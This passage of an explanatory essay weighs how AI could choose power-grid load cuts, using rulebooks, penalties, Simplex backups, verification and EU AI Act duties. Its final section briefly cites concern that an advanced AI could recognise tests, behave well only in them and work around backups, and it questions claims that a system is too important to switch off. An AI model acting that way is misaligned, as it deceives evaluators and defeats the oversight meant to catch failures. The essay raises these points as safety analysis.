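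Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars, a "rulebook" in which some rules outrank others. The ranking can be incomplete, which would be useful on a grid, where a regulator may be sure that a hospital outranks a school but have no view on whether a school outranks a food warehouse. With the school and the warehouse left unranked, the utility could alternate which one it disconnects.

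A drawback of strict ranking is that the controller applies a lower rule only after satisfying the higher ones as far as possible. It would black out 400 MW of homes to spare 1 MW of protected load, even if the protected site had a working generator.

This problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier example of reward weights, cutting 1 GW left a 2% chance of collapse, cutting 1.5 GW left 0.5%, and cutting 2 GW left 0.1%. A controller told to minimise that chance before anything else would cut 2 GW, and would cut still more if that lowered the chance by another thousandth of a percent. Engineers can avoid this by giving the top rule a target, though somebody has to choose it. If the target is a chance of collapse below 1%, the controller cuts 1.5 GW and uses the lower rules to choose which loads to cut.

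### Putting a price on each violation

Penalties allow trade-offs that strict ranking forbids. The designer assigns a penalty to each violation, and the controller chooses the action with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each gigawatt of unprotected load shed and 50 points for each gigawatt of protected load. The controller will then black out up to 50 MW of homes to keep 1 MW on at a protected site, but no more.

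Badly chosen penalties can make the controller cause a blackout. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 30 points for each gigawatt of deficit left uncovered and 50 points for cutting the last gigawatt of protected load. The controller leaves that load connected because the penalty is lower, the grid collapses, and the protected sites lose power along with everyone else. The designer's mistake is to make the penalty proportional to the deficit, when even a small remaining deficit can collapse the grid.

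A fixed penalty for collapse works better, but it has to be large enough. On a grid serving 20 GW of unprotected and 10 GW of protected demand, cutting all demand would add 520 penalty points. A collapse also cuts all demand, and for longer, so its penalty should exceed 520 points. The controller then never chooses a collapse over a cut that would prevent one, so penalties, like ranking, make preventing collapse the top priority.

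Albustami and colleagues designed a filter that uses penalties of this kind to set how far it relaxes a limit it cannot keep. They also calculate how far past the limits the grid could then drift, so the guarantee weakens by a known amount instead of disappearing.

For load shedding, a mix of ranking and pricing seems best. A ranking can cover grid survival and the broad classes of protected sites, because public authorities already state these as priorities. Within each class, prices can reflect duration, backup power and other differences that a ranking ignores.

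### A simple controller in reserve

Neither method helps if the program that applies it has a fault. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a common remedy in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor lets the complex controller run only while the simple one could still recover from whatever happens next, and switches to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible.

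Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls use the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The backup keeps the plane in the air, though it may fly less efficiently.

On a grid, under-frequency relays are the natural simple controller because they need no communication network and no model of the grid. A learned controller could act first and try to stop the frequency from falling by choosing better which load to disconnect. If it failed, the relays would act at their usual set points.

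The time the learned controller has to act depends on how fast frequency falls. At 1.25 hertz per second, it has 0.8 seconds before the first relays act at 49.0 hertz. At the 6 hertz per second seen in South Australia in 2016, it has 0.17 seconds, about the time a breaker takes to open, so it would be able to do almost nothing in the fastest emergencies.

A proper Simplex design would also give the learned controller its own feeders to shed, because every feeder it takes from the relays shrinks the set of states from which the relays can save the grid.

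The relays also differ from a backup flight controller because they save the grid by cutting off people's power. Handing over to them too early therefore does harm, whereas switching a plane to its backup controls unnecessarily mostly wastes fuel. When the relays have finished, the grid is stable but not back in its safe set, because operators still have to restore power to the customers who were cut off.

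### What a verifier can still prove

A verifier can prove that the controller never breaks a higher-ranked rule when breaking a lower-ranked one would have been enough, though it cannot prove that the controller harms nobody. In the example, this means the controller cuts protected load only after it has cut all the unprotected load, and then only as much as the grid needs.

A small program could check much of this before any breaker opens, without using any information about how the AI chose. It would confirm that the cut adds up to at least 6 GW, that no unprotected feeder drawing power remains connected, and that reconnecting any one protected feeder would bring the cut below 6 GW. Checking that no other combination of protected feeders does better is harder, because breakers open whole feeders and the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of feeders.

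The proof requires extra cuts. If the measurements of feeder demand may be wrong by 5%, the controller can rely on only 4.75 GW from the unprotected feeders, which measure 5 GW. It needs 1.25 GW more, and to be sure of that it must open protected feeders that measure 1.32 GW. This is almost a third more than the 1 GW it would need to cut from protected feeders if the measurements were exact.

Every safety proof also depends on its world model. If a model of Turkey's grid in 2015 had assumed that generators obey the grid code, the grid would have collapsed even with a valid proof.

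Engineers can extend the model to include faulty behaviour, such as generators disconnecting early. If any 2 GW of generation might do so, the scheme must be able to cut 8 GW, including 3 GW of protected load. It can cut 6 GW first and hold the other 2 GW in reserve, provided the relays have time to respond to the second loss. But a plan that had to cover every conceivable failure would soon have to cut more load than the grid has.

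Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a proven property holds for n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee over those ten seconds is about 90%, which is low for a last line of defence. If ε is 0.001%, the guarantee is 99.9%. Nobody knows ε for a collapsing grid, but it is surely higher than during normal operation.

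Existing grid proofs are much narrower. Albustami and colleagues calculated every state that two small test grids could reach when forecasts of demand and renewable output were somewhat wrong, and showed that all of those states stayed within the limits.

### Three roles for AI

Even with a perfect verifier, people would still have to decide how much AI should be allowed to do. There are good arguments for keeping it out of the last layer of protection entirely, for letting it prepare the relays in advance, and for letting it choose which loads to cut.

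**The last layer should stay fixed**, because it has to work when everything above it has failed, including the software. A relay that measures grid frequency itself does not share a model, a network or a supplier's update with the systems it backs up. Energy Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warns that an error in one algorithm could set off a feedback loop and cause a widespread failure. If the last layer uses the same kind of algorithm, it may fail for the same reason.

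In its guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), the British regulator Ofgem adds that AI systems, unlike other software, cannot be fully tested or completely explained. A single relay can be, but nobody can test a whole load-shedding scheme on a real country's grid, and part of India's scheme turned out to be switched off.

**AI could arm the relays within an approved order.** Every few minutes, a program would forecast the demand on each feeder and decide which relays to arm at which set point. It could move feeders only within the classes that a regulator had approved. The relays would still disconnect the feeders, so the AI would not have to work during the emergency.

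A simple checker could reject any table that put a protected feeder in the wrong class or left a stage too small. The relays would then keep the last accepted table. If the AI failed completely, the grid would still have a fixed scheme, as most grids do now.

**AI should choose the cuts in real time.** No one knows which generators have failed, what the voltage is or where the lines are overloaded until the emergency is under way. People cannot use that information within two seconds, and a table prepared earlier does not contain it. If a better choice would spare a hospital or prevent a blackout, refusing to make it also harms people.

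In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026), the British government's adviser on AI in clean energy, suggests training AI on operating records and simulated rare events, including the Iberian blackout, so that it learns from more emergencies than any human operator has faced. She also says that automatic grid operation within set limits is neither mature nor common anywhere.

### How each role copes with the wrong threat

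In Spain in 2025 the threat was high voltage, but the relays could respond only to low frequency. A fixed scheme cannot respond to dangers its designers left out. Once designers know about a danger, they can add another fixed scheme for it. For high voltage, this could be automatic switching of reactors, which needs no AI.

An AI that arms relays every few minutes would have had time to detect a problem in Spain, where voltage and power swung unusually for half an hour before the collapse. But changing the load-shedding order would not have helped, because cutting load was the wrong response. The AI would also have needed authority over reactors and power stations.

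Real-time AI could help most here, since it could absorb reactive power first and cut load only where voltage allowed. It also carries the most risk, because many machine-learning methods, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. A controller trained only on power shortages might have cut load in Spain faster and more precisely than the relays did, and raised the voltage further.

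### How each role copes with changing demand

On a sunny day, rooftop solar can leave a fixed scheme with too little net demand to cut, as it did in South Australia. Re-arming solves this if enough other feeders have relays and are drawing power. This may not need AI, because a program that sorts feeders by measured demand would provide most of the benefit. AI would mainly help by forecasting the next few minutes, for example when clouds are about to cover the solar panels. Bad forecasts could make every stage too small at once, so the checker should compare the table with live measurements.

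Real-time AI can use the demand at the moment of the cut, as long as its communication links survive the emergency.

Re-arming also reduces the advantage of real-time AI. Researchers usually compare a learned controller with fixed relays, some of which are badly out of date. If re-armed relays already cut about the right amount of load from the right class of feeder, the learned controller has much less left to improve.

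### Who answers for the cut?

With a fixed scheme, an investigator can find the list, the setting and the company that chose them. A program that arms relays leaves a table from before the emergency, which a regulator can compare with the approved order. A neural network that picks feeders in a tenth of a second leaves logs, but engineers may or may not be able to work out from them why it cut one street and not the next.

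Even if the company could not explain every choice, ranked rules would let it show that the controller never cut power to a hospital while unprotected load remained. That would answer the most serious complaint, but not that of a resident whose street loses power every time.

Ofgem expects companies to make clear who is accountable for an AI system and its supply chain throughout the system's life. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) acknowledges that many rules were written for static, predictable systems, and asks the industry how accountability should change as more decisions become automatic. The answers are due in November 2026, so British policy on this is still unsettled.

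Present evidence best supports using AI to arm relays within an approved order, with fixed settings as the fallback. This addresses the most common weakness of load shedding, that feeders carry less demand than planned, and people can check the AI's output before it affects anyone. Real-time control makes sense sooner for actions that disconnect nobody, such as connecting reactors, charging batteries or slowing a data centre's processors. Mistakes in these actions can still disturb the grid, but they do not cut off power to a hospital.

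### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. An AI program that chooses which customers to disconnect would almost certainly qualify, and one that arms the relays probably would too. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it excludes ordinary relays and dynamic arming based on the direction of power flow.

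The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document the design, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The company using it must assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. The Iberian investigation took longer than that minimum.

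These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, summarised in The National Law Review in July 2026, took effect that month and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for electricity supply.

The requirement for a stop button fits emergency control badly. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". If an operator stops an arming program, the relays keep their last table. But stopping a real-time controller halfway through a cut could leave the grid 3 GW short. To comply in any useful sense, its designers would need a Simplex-style backup that finishes the cut.

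The Act also requires less outside review than North American practice does for special protection schemes. Developers of AI for electricity supply generally assess their own compliance, without an independent body. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts these systems from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must carry out for most other high-risk systems. Its requirements therefore deal largely with whether the controller works and barely address whom it disconnects. National regulators would have to address this when they approve the lists of protected users.

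### What may not carry over to other AI systems

Self-driving cars, medical devices and water-supply controllers can also face emergencies in which stopping is dangerous. Engineers designing their fallbacks could borrow the grid practice of ranking harms in advance and keeping a simple backup, but that practice depends on conditions that other systems may lack.

Grid frequency is a single number that a cheap relay can act on without identifying the cause of the trouble. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI system that gives medical advice or manages a company's accounts is about to do serious harm.

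The actions are also few and mostly reversible. A breaker is open or closed, engineers know roughly what opening it will do, and operators can close it again an hour later. An AI agent that writes software or sends messages has far more possible actions, and it may be impossible to undo them. It may also be impossible to list them in advance, which makes ranking their harms much harder.

Grid engineers also mostly guard against hazards, such as lightning, that don't adapt to a protection scheme, although a hacker might look for gaps in one. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned about advanced AI that behaves well in tests because it can recognise them. A backup designed for random failures could be much less reliable against an AI that works around it.

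Stopping is close to harmless for many AI systems. If a chatbot goes offline, people are inconvenienced, but few are in danger. A developer who claimed that such a system was too important to switch off would need to show who would be hurt, how badly and how soon, as grid engineers can for a blackout.
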